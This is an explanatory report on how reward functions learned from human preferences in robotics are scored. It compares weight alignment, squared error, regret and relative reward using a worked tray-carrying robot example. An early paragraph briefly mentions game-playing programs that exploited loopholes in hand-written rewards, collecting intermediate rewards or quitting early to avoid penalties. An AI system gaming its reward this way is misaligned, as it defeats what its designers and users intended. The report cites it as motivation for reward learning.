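# Evaluating learned reward functions in human-robot interaction

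## Learning a robot's reward from a person, and what a score of it should tell us

In reward learning, a robot infers what a person wants from their choices, corrections or demonstrations. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns higher numbers to behaviour the person likes better. The robot then searches for the behaviour with the highest number and carries it out.

Researchers who develop such methods use several scores to judge the learned reward function, and these scores can disagree. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, reviewed the common ones and argued that neither of the two main kinds reliably indicates how well a robot has adapted to its user. Their argument depends on a few concepts that nearly all of this work shares, so those come first.

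### Why robots learn rewards, and what people supply

Reward functions written by hand often fail, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues explain in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Success is hard to define formally for a household robot or a car in city traffic, and a system optimising a slightly wrong definition tends to exploit its loopholes. They cite game-playing programs that collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal, and others that left the game early to avoid a penalty.

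Users also differ. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) worked with a robot arm that serves drinks. One customer may want juice and another milk, and they may disagree about whether the arm should pass over the stove, so no single hand-written rule suits both.

A person can give a robot a demonstration by guiding its arm by hand, by remote control or in virtual reality. Inferring a reward from demonstrations is called inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) give reasons not to rely on them alone. Arms with many joints are hard to steer, and several participants in their study complained of this. People also do not always demonstrate what they want. According to earlier research that Bıyık and colleagues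 cite, people prefer an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do.

Comparisons require less of the person. The robot shows two trajectories, or complete motions, and the person picks the better one. Each answer yields at most one bit of information, so the choice of question matters. Bıyık and colleagues give the example of a car that must learn how fast to merge, somewhere between 20 and 30 mph. The question that splits the range most evenly is whether the user would rather merge at 24.9 or 25.1 mph, but no passenger could answer it. They therefore look for questions that the person could answer with confidence but whose answers the robot is unsure of.

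Richer variants let a person rank several trajectories or, in the method of Wilde and colleagues, move a slider to show how strongly they prefer one of two. A person can also correct the robot while it moves. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) describes a line of work that treats a push on the arm as evidence about the person's hidden reward function. The paper adds a second kind of correction, in which the person moves something in the scene instead.

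These sources of evidence can also be combined. Bıyık and colleagues started from one demonstration and then asked comparison questions. After ten questions, their robot scored as well as a robot without the demonstration did after 30 questions in a driving simulator, 35 in a simulated lunar landing and 20 with a simulated arm. The score compared the learned weights with the true ones, and a computer program answered the questions in place of a person. The finding is useful if that score is meaningful. Many claims that one learning method beats another rely on the same kind of test.

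### Weights, planner and task instance

Most work in this area assumes a reward function with a very simple shape. An expert chooses a few features, which are measured properties of a trajectory, such as its length. The reward is then a weighted sum of them:

R(T, w) = w · φ(T) = w₁φ₁(T) + … + wₙφₙ(T)

Here T is a trajectory, φ(T) is the list of its feature values, and w is a list of weights expressing how much a user cares about each feature. The user's true weights are w*, and the robot's estimate of them is w′. The features are fixed in advance, so the robot only needs to learn w* to learn what the user wants.

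The assumption is old but still in use. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, use it for a robot arm that carries a coffee cup, with four relevant features: distance to a laptop, height above the table, distance to a person, and how upright the cup stays. But *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) points out that hand-coded features must be expressive enough to capture what the user wants, and *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) adds that robots will inevitably meet features nobody programmed in. If a user minds motor noise and noise is not among the features, no choice of weights will represent that user's preferences correctly.

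Consider a robot that carries a tray through a room with people in it. It has two features, metres travelled and seconds spent close to a person. Both are costs, so the reward is minus their weighted sum:

R = −(w₁ × metres + w₂ × seconds)

Let the user's true weights be w* = (0.6, 0.8). The ratio 0.8/0.6 means that this user would accept up to about 1.33 metres of extra travel to spare someone one second of having the robot close by. Multiplying both weights by ten would not change that ratio or the user's ranking of all possible routes, so researchers usually fix or limit the length of the weight vector.

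Each time the robot carries a tray, it faces a task instance, a single planning problem with its own start, goal, obstacles and available trajectories. Suppose the first room offers two routes. The long one runs 20 metres around the edge, with no time near people. The short one runs 8 metres through the middle, with 15 seconds close to people. Under the user's weights, the long route has a penalty of 0.6 × 20 = 12 and the short one 0.6 × 8 + 0.8 × 15 = 16.8, so the user would prefer the long route.

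Whether it does so depends on the planner, the procedure that turns a reward function into the trajectory the robot executes. Given weights w, the planner returns the trajectory T that maximises R(T, w). Nobody has w*, so the planner uses the estimate w′, and a person's preferences affect the motion only through that estimate. The motion may not change smoothly with the weights. In this room, the planner has only two possible outputs, so a small change in the weights will either leave the route unchanged or switch it to the other one.

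Some papers state the same problem as a Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount on later rewards. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy has the highest expected total reward. When the starting state is fixed and nothing happens by chance, a policy produces one trajectory and the two descriptions agree.

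### How answers become weights

To learn from a person's choices the robot needs some assumption about how weights produce choices. The usual one is that better options are exponentially more likely. For a choice between two trajectories,

P(user picks T₁ over T₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β [R(T₁, w*) − R(T₂, w*)]))

This is the Bradley-Terry model, and its extension to larger sets of options is the Boltzmann model. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. When β = 0, the person is equally likely to pick either option, and when β is large, the person almost always picks the better one. The tray-carrying robot's two routes differ by 4.8 in the user's reward. With β = 1, the model gives a 99.2% chance that the user picks the long route, and with β = 0.1, the chance is only 62%.

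The robot uses this model to infer the weights from the person's answers. It starts with a probability distribution over possible weights, and after each answer it raises the probability of weights under which that answer was likely and lowers the rest. Its estimate w′ is often the average of the resulting distribution. Wilde and colleagues give a geometric description for a user who never errs, in which each answer removes the part of the weight space that would have led to the opposite answer. When the tray robot's user picks the long route, which adds 12 metres and saves 15 seconds, the robot can discard all weights with w₂/w₁ below 0.8, but every ratio above 0.8 remains possible.

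Kaufmann and colleagues list several advantages of the exponential model, chiefly that its formula is easy to optimise, and many disadvantages. A question's wording, its place in the sequence and the person's tiredness all shift the answers systematically, which a random noise term does not capture. The robot also cannot work out β from the choices alone, because a reliable person with mild preferences and an erratic one with strong preferences give the same pattern of answers. Merker and colleagues relax the model in one respect by giving each feature its own coefficient, so that a feature the person overlooked can drop out of the formula for that question.

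### Simulated users

We can't directly check whether a method has found a person's w*, because we don't know w*. People can't state their weights as numbers such as (0.6, 0.8), and if they could, we wouldn't need to learn them. Wilde and Alonso-Mora conclude that developing and validating these algorithms requires numerical experiments where the true reward function is known, which in practice means simulating users.

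A simulated user is a program with known true weights that answers the robot's questions in place of a person. The researcher draws a weight vector w*, often at random, and the program feeds it into a choice model to generate each answer. The learning algorithm sees only the answers, and afterwards the researcher compares the weights it learned with w*. Simulations are also easy to repeat. Bıyık and colleagues ran each one 100 times in their comparison of two ways to choose questions.

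Simulated users have become more elaborate. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), each simulated user has its own weight vector and makes five kinds of error, including random answers, short-sighted answers and skipped questions. Merker and colleagues simulate a demonstrator who neglects one or two features entirely. But a simulated user makes only the errors that someone thought to program. Wilde and colleagues note that real users may attend to different features from the robot, may not follow a linear rule, or may be uncertain. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper by Merker, Walker and Bobu, points out that a simulation can show whether better-aimed demonstrations improve learning, but not whether real people can use the robot's hints to produce such demonstrations.

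A halfway option is to recruit real people and tell them what to want. In the user study of *CRED* (2026), the instructions defined a true reward with explicit weights, for example on path length and on the distance a robot travels over grass or asphalt. Merker and colleagues told their twelve participants to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table and keep away from both the laptop and the human. The answers then come from real people, whose attention can lapse, and the researcher still has a w* to compare with, although the researcher chose it. Such a study tests whether the robot can learn a preference that a person was asked to hold, which is probably easier than learning one the person has never put into words.

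### What one might want to know

Even given w*, the question "is w′ a good estimate?" has at least three meanings. We might be asking whether the robot has recovered the person's preferences, whether it behaves well in the current situation, or whether it will behave well in other situations.

If w′ equals w*, the answer to all three questions is yes, because the planner will return the user's favourite trajectory in any task instance with the same features. After a limited number of questions to the user, w′ is hardly ever exact, and the three answers can differ. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that the induced behaviour matters rather than the exact weights, since many different weights induce the same behaviour. On that view, a robot can fail to recover the user's preferences without behaving any worse.

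The trouble with that view, at least in its simplest form, is that a robot's behaviour depends on its surroundings. Wilde and Alonso-Mora use the example of a robot that has learned to carry dishes around one kitchen. A score of its behaviour there gives no direct information about how it will behave in another kitchen. A similar problem appeared in the user study of Bıyık and colleagues, where participants taught a robot arm to reach a goal without hitting a block. The version that learned only from demonstrations had in several cases put too much weight on avoiding the block. In one test scene, where the block stood closer to the robot than during training, the arm did not try to reach the goal, because the learned reward penalised going near the block more than it rewarded reaching the goal. A score from the training scene alone could easily have missed this fault.

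The measures in use fall into four families. Parameter-based measures compare w′ with w* directly, without planning. Behaviour-based measures, which Wilde and Alonso-Mora call reward-based, score the behaviour planned with w′ using the user's true reward. Predictive measures test how well the learned reward predicts human judgements that the robot did not use in training, so they don't need w*. Reward distances measure how far apart two whole reward functions are, without training a policy on either.

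Any of these measures can misrank two reward estimates, which matters more than simple inaccuracy. A measure misranks two estimates when it scores one higher even though the robot using the higher-scored estimate behaves worse by the user's true reward. If a researcher only wants to know which of two algorithms to keep, scoring every estimate too high by the same amount does no harm, but misranking does. The definition doesn't specify the robot's environment, so a ranking can be correct in one room and wrong in another.

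### Two rooms and three estimates

The tray-carrying robot can illustrate all of this with numbers. The example is invented for this report and doesn't come from an experiment. The user's weights are still (0.6, 0.8), but we now add a second room, where the route around the edge is 40 metres and the route through the middle is 10 metres, with 10 seconds close to people.

| Room | Route | Metres | Seconds close to a person | User's cost |
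|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | long | 20 | 0 | **12** |
| 1 | short | 8 | 15 | 16.8 |
| 2 | long | 40 | 0 | 24 |
| 2 | short | 10 | 10 | **14** |

The lower cost in each room is in bold. The user wants the long route in room 1 and the short one in room 2. These preferences are consistent, because the user will accept up to 1.33 extra metres for every second saved. The detour takes 0.8 extra metres per second saved in room 1 and 3 in room 2.

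Suppose three learning algorithms produce the estimates A = (0.8, 0.6), B = (0.28, 0.96) and C = (1, 0). The planner takes a detour whenever w₂/w₁ exceeds the number of extra metres the detour adds per second saved, so each estimate determines the route in each room.

| Weights | Metres accepted per second saved | Route in room 1 | Route in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, w* = (0.6, 0.8) | 1.33 | long | short |
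| A = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.75 | short | short |
| B = (0.28, 0.96) | 3.43 | long | long |
| C = (1, 0) | 0 | short | short |

None of the three gets both rooms right. With A the robot errs in room 1, where the ratio of 0.75 falls just short of the 0.8 required, and with B it errs in room 2, also by a small margin. C gives no weight to people's comfort, yet in these two rooms the robot takes the same routes with C as with A. In a third room where a detour of one metre saved ten seconds, the robot would step aside with A but go straight through with C.

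## Comparing the learned weights with the true weights

Parameter-based measures use only the estimate w′ and the true weights w*. They don't depend on the room, the route or the planner, so each of the tray robot's estimates (A, B and C) gets a single score that applies in every room.

### Alignment and squared error

Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors:

α(w′, w*) = (w′ · w*) / (‖w′‖ ‖w*‖)

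Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, the square root of the sum of its squared components. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The tray robot's weights are never negative, so its score can't be −1. All the vectors in the example have length 1, so A scores 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. B scores 0.936 and C scores 0.6.

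Mean squared weight error averages the squared differences over the n features:

MSE(w′, w*) = [(w′₁ − w*₁)² + … + (w′ₙ − w*ₙ)²] / n

Lower is better here. A is off by 0.2 on both weights, which gives an error of 0.04.

| Weights | Alignment | Mean squared error | User's cost in room 1 | User's cost in room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User, w* = (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 0 | 12 | 14 |
| A = (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.04 | 16.8 | 14 |
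| B = (0.28, 0.96) | 0.936 | 0.064 | 12 | 24 |
| C = (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.4 | 16.8 | 14 |

When both vectors have length 1, the mean squared error equals 2(1 − α)/n, so the two measures rank estimates in the same order. They can disagree when the lengths differ. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) limits the length to at most 1, which still allows shorter vectors. Suppose the robot's estimate is (0.3, 0.4), half of w*. The robot plans the user's favourite route in every room and the estimate's alignment is 1, but its mean squared error is 0.125, worse than A's or B's.

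Learned weights can easily have the right direction but the wrong length. For example, if a robot is unsure which of several unit-length vectors is right and reports their average, that average has a length less than 1. Squared error then penalises the robot for being unsure as well as for being wrong. The length makes no difference to the planner, although in the exponential choice model longer weights mean a more decisive user.

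### Who uses these scores

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues introduced alignment in *Active preference-based learning of reward functions*, a 2017 paper about learning driving preferences from comparisons. Bıyık and Sadigh used it to test whether a robot could save time by preparing its questions in batches of ten. They note that an alignment close to 1 shows that the estimate has converged on the true vector. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) used the same score in *Asking Easy Questions* to compare ways of choosing questions.

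*Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulić and Smith, 2020) converts alignment into an error between 0 and 1 by taking ½(1 − α). On this scale, A has an error of 0.02 and B an error of 0.032. The paper is also an early source of the objections discussed below.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora list two papers that use squared error. In *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), a robot has to learn several weight vectors at once because different people rank the same trajectories differently. For example, the robot puts a banana on one of three shelves, and users disagree about which shelf is right. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports the distance between the learned and true reward vectors as a secondary measure. Its primary measure is regret, the true reward lost because the robot follows its estimate instead of w*.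 *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) also reports both squared error and regret. Its reward functions are lists of four numbers, so squared error is easy to compute, but the paper adds regret because people usually infer a reward to train an agent on it.

### The case for comparing weights

The main advantage of comparing weights is that the score doesn't depend on the task instance. In their work on slider feedback, Wilde and colleagues call alignment "global", meaning that it can't differ between training and test. Exact weights also give the best behaviour in every kitchen, which a good score for behaviour in one kitchen doesn't guarantee.

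Comparing weights also takes little computation, because it doesn't require running a planner. It separates errors in the learned reward from errors in training or planning as well. Ellis and colleagues observe that when researchers judge a learned reward by training a policy on it, a failure of the training can look like a failure of the reward. A robot with perfect weights and a poor planner still has an alignment of 1, which is the right result if the aim is to measure what the robot learned about the user.

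But the maximum-regret paper treats independence from the task instance as a defect. It argues that weight error can't serve as a test error because it has the same value in every training and test instance, whatever the robot does there. According to the paper, weight error gives no insight into how the learned preferences will carry over to a new situation unless the error is exactly zero.

Both sides agree about an alignment of exactly 1 but disagree about the value of getting close, which is what usually happens in practice. If an alignment of 0.96 guaranteed nearly the best behaviour everywhere, it would be convenient to use a single score for all rooms.

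### High alignment and a large loss

In room 1, A has the higher alignment, but its planner sends the robot through the middle of the room, at a cost to the user of 16.8. With B, the robot takes the long route, at a cost of 12. Alignment and squared error therefore both misrank A and B in this room. The extra cost of 4.8 with A is as bad for this user as 8 more metres of travel, at 0.6 per metre.

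In Room 2, alignment correctly ranks A above B, but it also ranks B (0.936) far above C (0.6), even though C is better. C ignores people altogether and still produces the route this user wants, while B sends the robot on a detour with a cost of 24 instead of 14.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora prove that the loss, the difference in reward between the user's best trajectory and the learned one, has no upper limit. This holds for any estimate whose alignment is at least some δ but below 1, however close δ is to 1 (Theorem 1). The same holds for mean squared error. Their proof is in the paper's supplementary material; the derivation here is independent of it and starts from the tray robot.

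If room 1 is enlarged by a factor k, the long route is 20k metres with nobody near it, and the short route is 8k metres with 15k seconds close to people. Both routes' costs grow by the factor k under any weights, so the planner's choice with A doesn't change. Under the user's weights, the chosen route has a cost of 16.8k and the other route 12k, so the regret is 4.8k. The regret grows without bound as k increases, reaching 480 at k = 100 and 4,800 at k = 1,000. A's alignment stays at 0.96 because the weights don't change.

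The same construction works at any alignment below 1. Scale both weight vectors to length 1 and imagine two trajectories whose features differ by k(w* − w′):

φ(T₁) − φ(T₂) = k(w* − w′)

Under the true weights, T₁ is better than T₂ by k(w* · w* − w* · w′) = k(1 − α). Under the estimated weights, T₁ is worse by the same amount, so the planner chooses T₂ and the user loses k(1 − α). If α is 0.9999, the loss is only k/10,000, but k can be arbitrarily large.

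One could reply that this is only a matter of scale. Enlarging the room multiplies every penalty by k, so the user's penalty is always 40% larger than necessary. Relative reward, the ratio of the best achievable result to the robot's, stays at 12/16.8 = 0.71 for every k. Alignment may therefore be a reasonable guide to proportional losses, even if it can't limit absolute ones.

In the worst case, learned weights that align almost perfectly with the true weights can still produce a low relative reward. For example, a user with w* = (0.99, 0.01) cares almost entirely about distance, and the estimate w′ = (1, 0) has an alignment of 0.99995 with those weights. One route is 10 metres long with nobody nearby. A second is 9.9 metres long but keeps the robot close to someone for 100,000 seconds, or nearly 28 hours. A planner using w′ chooses the second route because it is 10 centimetres shorter.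 Under w*, that route has a penalty of about 1,010, compared with 9.9 for the first, so the relative reward is about 0.01.

### The choice of units

The 28-hour example is logically sound, but it depends on a peculiar choice of time unit. The user's weight of 0.01 looks negligible only because it is a weight per second. If the designer had measured time in units of 100,000 seconds, the user's weights would be (0.99, 1,000) and the estimate would still be (1, 0). The alignment would then be about 0.001, and the estimate would clearly look bad.

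So alignment depends on the units of the features, even in ordinary comparisons. Suppose the tray robot's designer had recorded closeness to people in minutes instead of seconds. Every weight on closeness would be sixty times larger, giving w* = (0.6, 48), A = (0.8, 36) and B = (0.28, 57.6). No one's preferences would change, and the robot would take the same routes in both rooms. But A's alignment would be 0.99995 and B's 0.99997, so B would rank above A instead of below it.

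A designer can reduce the problem by scaling each feature to its typical range, so that a difference of 1 means roughly the same for all of them. This sensible precaution would have exposed the bad estimate in the 28-hour example, but it requires the designer to decide which rooms are typical. A person's living room and a hospital corridor would give different ranges for time spent near people, and might give different rankings of the same two estimates. The score therefore still depends on the choice of rooms, even though it no longer refers to any particular one.

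### When the features have limits

Theorem 1 also requires features that can grow without limit, but a real robot moves in a limited space. If the feature vectors of any two trajectories within a given task instance are at most a distance D apart, then alignment does limit regret.

Let T* be the user's best trajectory, T′ the one the robot plans, and let both weight vectors have length 1. The regret is w* · [φ(T*) − φ(T′)]. The planner chose T′ because it was at least as good as T* under w′, so w′ · [φ(T*) − φ(T′)] is zero or negative. Subtracting it from the regret can't make the result smaller:

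regret ≤ (w* − w′) · [φ(T*) − φ(T′)] ≤ ‖w* − w′‖ × D = D · √(2(1 − α))

The last step uses the fact that two unit vectors with alignment α are √(2(1 − α)) apart.

In room 1 the two routes differ by 12 metres and 15 seconds, so D is √(12² + 15²), or about 19.2. With A's alignment of 0.96, the regret can be at most 19.2 × 0.283 = 5.4, and the actual regret is 4.8. In room 2 the limit for B is 11.3 and the regret is 10. The formula generally gives a tight limit. In the 28-hour example, D is about 100,000 and the limit is 1,010, which equals the actual regret once the user's weights are scaled to length 1.

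This makes Theorem 1 less alarming. If the features are bounded, regret must shrink to zero as alignment approaches 1, and a researcher who knows D can work out how good an alignment the robot needs. But the bound on regret falls slowly. With unit-length weights, regret can never exceed D, whatever the estimate. An alignment of 0.99 lowers that bound to 14% of D, and 0.999 lowers it to 4.5%. To halve the bound, the robot has to cut the gap between its alignment and 1 to a quarter of its size.

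Robots in published simulations often don't reach that alignment. In one of Wilde and colleagues' experiments with their slider method, the best average alignment after twenty questions was 0.86. At that alignment, the formula guarantees only that the user will lose no more than 53% of D, which is a weak guarantee because it allows about half of the largest possible loss.

The limit can also misrank estimates. In room 1 it is 5.4 for A and 6.9 for B, so it ranks them in the same order as alignment does, but B's actual regret is zero because its errors don't lead to worse behavior in that room.

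### Errors in different directions

A overvalues distance and B overvalues people's comfort. Alignment can misrank two estimates only if their errors differ in direction like this. If the robot's estimate moves straight away from w*, its behaviour can only stay the same or get worse under the user's true reward.

To see why, take two estimates on a straight line from w*, a nearer one w* + s·v and a farther one w* + t·v, where v is the direction of the error and t is larger than s. The planner returns T₁ for the nearer estimate and T₂ for the farther one. Write Δ for φ(T₁) − φ(T₂). Because each trajectory is best under its own weights,

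w* · Δ + s(v · Δ) ≥ 0 and w* · Δ + t(v · Δ) ≤ 0

If the user liked T₂ better, w* · Δ would be negative, so the inequality on the left could hold only if v · Δ were positive. Replacing s with the larger number t would then increase the sum and make it positive, which would contradict the inequality on the right. So the user likes T₁ at least as much as T₂.

Only the direction of a weight vector matters to the planner, so the same result holds when an estimate turns steadily away from w* instead of moving along a line. For example, A and C both overvalue distance, and A lies between w* and C, so in any room the user will be no worse off with A than with C, and alignment ranks the two correctly. Alignment is not guaranteed to rank B correctly against either of them, because B lies on the other side of w*.

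With two features, an estimate can err on only two sides of w*. With three, the estimates at a given angle from w* form a circle around it, and each additional feature adds another dimension of possible errors. Two learning algorithms that work on an eight-feature problem will almost never produce estimates that line up with w* in this way. For most pairs of estimates, the one with the lower alignment may therefore still do better on some task instance. How often that happens is an empirical question, and Wilde and Alonso-Mora measured the relationship in simulated robots.

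### Jumps and plateaus

The result about moving straight away from w* allows behaviour to get worse suddenly. If the estimate in room 1 starts at C and turns slowly towards the user's weights, the user's cost stays at 16.8 as the alignment rises from 0.6 to 0.9. At an alignment of about 0.968, the estimate makes it worth travelling 0.8 extra metres for each second saved, so the planner switches to the long route and the cost falls to 12. A has an alignment of 0.96, just below the point where the planner switches.

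If we keep turning the estimate past w* and B, the cost in room 1 stays at 12 all the way to (0, 1), which ignores distance completely. The robot behaves perfectly in this room with that estimate, whose alignment is 0.8, but not with A, whose alignment is 0.96.

Wilde and Alonso-Mora describe how the reward of the planned trajectory depends on the user's true weights and the estimated weights. If we fix the estimate and vary the true weights, the trajectory stays the same and its reward is a linear function of the true weights. If we fix the true weights and vary the estimate, the reward is generally a non-linear function of the estimate, because the trajectory changes only when the planner finds a different optimum. For a planner that chooses among finitely many trajectories, the reward stays constant over ranges of estimates and jumps between them.

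*Improving User Specifications for Robot Behavior through Active Preference Learning* (2019) calls a set of weights with the same optimal path an equivalence region. Room 1 has two such regions, one on each side of a ratio of 0.8. An earlier algorithm in *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions* (2019) learns which region contains the user's weights instead of the exact weights. If the user never errs, the robot can stop asking once a single region remains, because all the weights in it give the same optimal path. In room 1, the user's choice of the long route is enough to leave one region, so the robot can stop with an estimate as poorly aligned with the true weights as (0, 1).

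Plateaus also occur when a robot can move freely instead of choosing from a list of routes. Wilde and Alonso-Mora explain that when such a robot has to get around an obstacle, many different weights lead it to pass as close as it safely can on one side. It crosses to the other side only when the weight on path length is high enough.

The maximum-regret paper shows the effect in a driving simulator with continuous states and actions. Wilde, Kulić and Smith drew 3,000 random weight vectors, planned a path for each, and computed the weight error and path error relative to a fixed user. The weight errors were spread evenly over their range, but the path errors, which compare costs under the user's own weights, clustered at a few values. A difference in weights could therefore correspond to no difference in cost, or to a large one.

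### Low alignment and perfect behaviour

Plateaus can also make alignment too pessimistic. If the tray robot works in the evening, when everyone has gone home, no route has any seconds close to people, so cost depends only on metres. Any estimate with a positive weight on metres then leads to the shortest route, which is also the one the user wants. C's alignment is 0.6, but the robot makes no mistakes with it. Ellis and colleagues raise a related objection to methods that try to learn every weight equally well. Some weights affect only a small share of the possible trajectories, and these matter less when the goal is to compare trajectories correctly. Alignment doesn't account for this either, and the weight on people's comfort counts just as heavily in an empty building.

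C behaves well only until people return in the morning, but an estimate can have poor alignment and still work perfectly in every room. Suppose the robot had a third feature, battery charge, and always used one unit of it per metre. Let the user's weights on metres, seconds and charge be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the estimate (0, 0.8, 0.6). The robot has attributed the user's dislike of long routes to battery use. Since metres and charge always increase together, the two vectors assign the same penalty to any given route in any room, but their alignment is only 0.64. Asking the user more questions could not correct the estimate, because the answers would never distinguish the two vectors.

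Results in Wilde and colleagues' slider paper fit this pattern. They simulated 71 users in a driving task with ten features and ran each learning method 284 times. Some simulated users chose between two trajectories or called them about equal; others answered with the slider. The robot picked its questions at random, by information gain (which aims to reduce uncertainty about the weights) or by maximum regret (which pairs trajectories so that each would be a bad outcome for a user who wanted the other). These are the averages after twenty questions, with a relative reward of 1 for the best possible behaviour:

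| Feedback | How the robot picks questions | Alignment | Relative reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | information gain | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| Choice | maximum regret | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| Choice | random | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Slider | information gain | 0.86 | 1 |
| Slider | maximum regret | 0.76 | 1 |
| Slider | random | 0.75 | 0.97 |

Alignment and relative reward are related, since the lowest alignment goes with the lowest reward and the highest with the highest, but alignment predicts reward only loosely. With the slider, information gain has an alignment 0.10 higher than maximum regret, but the robot's behaviour was optimal with both. A researcher who looked only at alignment would have concluded that information gain was clearly the better method. Choice feedback with information gain has a higher alignment than the slider with maximum regret, 0.77 against 0.76, and a lower relative reward, but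 this is weaker evidence because the difference in alignment is so small.

That conclusion might be right for another driving task, where the more accurate weights could help, but the relative rewards in this experiment come from the task in which the robot learned.

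## Scoring the behaviour that the learned reward produces

Relative reward is one of several behaviour-based measures. All of them use the user's true weights w* to score the trajectory T′ planned with the learned weights w′, so a difference between w′ and w* affects the score only if it changes the trajectory.

### Returned reward, relative reward and regret

The simplest of these measures is the returned reward, R(T′, w*), which is the number that the user's reward function assigns to what the robot did. In the tray robot's first room, it is −16.8 with estimate A and −12 with B. Researchers also use sums of reward outside preference learning. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020), a survey of robots that learn by trial and error around people, lists the reward collected over time as the most common evaluation. Several of the surveyed studies reported only how learning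 progressed and didn't mention how a participant would perceive the learned behaviour.

A returned reward is hard to interpret on its own. With A, the tray robot collects −16.8 in room 1 and −14 in room 2. The numbers are close, but in room 1 the robot took the worse of two routes and in room 2 it did as well as it could. The remaining measures therefore compare T′ with the user's best trajectory, T*:

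absolute regret = R(T*, w*) − R(T′, w*)

relative reward = R(T′, w*) / R(T*, w*)

relative regret = 1 − relative reward

The best possible value is 0 for both kinds of regret and 1 for relative reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora specify that the relative reward ratio must be inverted when rewards are negative, as the tray robot's are. A's score in room 1 is therefore −12/−16.8 = 0.71, the best possible reward divided by the actual reward. Without the inversion, it would be −16.8/−12 = 1.4, which is higher than the best possible value.

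| Measure | A, room 1 | B, room 1 | A, room 2 | B, room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Returned reward | −16.8 | −12 | −14 | −24 |
| Absolute regret | 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Relative reward | 0.71 | 1 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Relative regret | 0.29 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 |

Estimate C leads to the same routes as A in both rooms, so it gets the same scores as A.

Work on inverse reinforcement learning usually deals with policies, and the robot may start in different states or meet with chance events. The usual measure there is the expected value difference:

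EVD = G(π*) − G(π′)

G(π) is the expected total true reward, with any discount on later rewards, when the robot follows policy π. The policy π* is best for the true reward, and π′ is best for the learned reward. If the starting state is fixed and nothing happens by chance, the expected value difference is the absolute regret. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) call it simply regret in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*.

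The expected value difference is an average over starting states, so it depends on how often the robot starts in each one. Suppose the tray robot starts in room 1 with probability p and otherwise in room 2. The expected value difference is then 4.8p for A and 10(1 − p) for B. If both rooms are equally likely, A is better, with 2.4 against B's 5. If the robot starts in room 1 on 80% of occasions, B is better, with 2 against A's 3.84. The order switches at a p of about 0.68. Two researchers with different ideas of a typical day could therefore rank the same two estimates differently.

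Absolute regret is also useful when w* is unknown because, as Wilde and Alonso-Mora note, it is a convex function of the true weights for a fixed trajectory. A convex function on a region with straight edges is largest at one of the corners, so the robot can find its worst possible regret by checking the corners of the set of weights that are still possible. When the tray robot's user picks the long route in room 1, the robot learns that w₂/w₁ is at least 0.8. If the weights sum to 1, the possible weights (w₁, w₂) range from (0.56, 0.44) to (0, 1), and the robot only needs to check these two endpoints. In room 2, the short route has a regret of at most 10, reached at (0, 1), and the long route has a regret of at most 12.2, reached at (0.56, 0.44). A robot that minimises its worst possible regret would therefore take the short route.

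### What these measures get right

Behaviour-based measures score what a user sees the robot do, such as going around a room or through the middle of it, rather than the weight vector, which the user never sees. If the planner returns the user's favourite trajectory, the estimate gets the highest score, however odd its weights are. Wilde and colleagues give this as the main advantage of relative reward over alignment.

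Scoring behaviour also avoids several of the problems with comparing weights. Recording time near people in minutes instead of seconds changed which of A and B had the better alignment, but it changes neither the routes nor their true reward, so regret and relative reward stay the same. Attributing the user's dislike of long routes to battery use doesn't worsen the score either, as long as battery use and distance always vary together. The learned reward also doesn't need weights on the same features as the true one. It could be a neural network that takes camera images as input, provided that a planner or a training algorithm can optimise it and that somebody can evaluate the resulting behaviour.

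Scoring behaviour requires extra computation because the researcher has to run the planner for every estimate in every task instance. The computation is trivial with two routes but substantial if the robot needs days of simulated practice to find a good policy.

### Constants and scale

A user's preferences stay the same if we multiply all rewards by ten or add twenty to each of them. Absolute regret becomes ten times larger when we multiply but doesn't change when we add. Relative reward changes only when we add.

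For example, suppose the user values delivering the tray at 20 points, whichever route the robot takes. In room 1, the long route is then worth 20 − 12 = 8 and the short one 20 − 16.8 = 3.2, so A's relative reward falls from 0.71 to 0.4. If delivering the tray is worth 100 points, A's relative reward rises to 83.2/88 = 0.95. The robot takes the same route in every case, and the absolute regret is still 4.8.

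With a delivery worth 20 points, the two routes in room 2 are worth 6 and −4, and B's ratio is −0.67. That number no longer means a share of the best achievable reward. Wilde and Alonso-Mora say that some normalisation is necessary when rewards can be both positive and negative. One option is to measure everything from the worst available trajectory, with reward R_min:

normalised reward = (R(T′, w*) − R_min) / (R(T*, w*) − R_min)

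Neither change affects this score, but it depends on how bad the worst trajectory is. With two routes in room 1, A scores 0 because it leads to the worse one. Adding a third route of 100 metres, with a cost of 60, raises A's score to 0.9, even though no planner would ever take that route.

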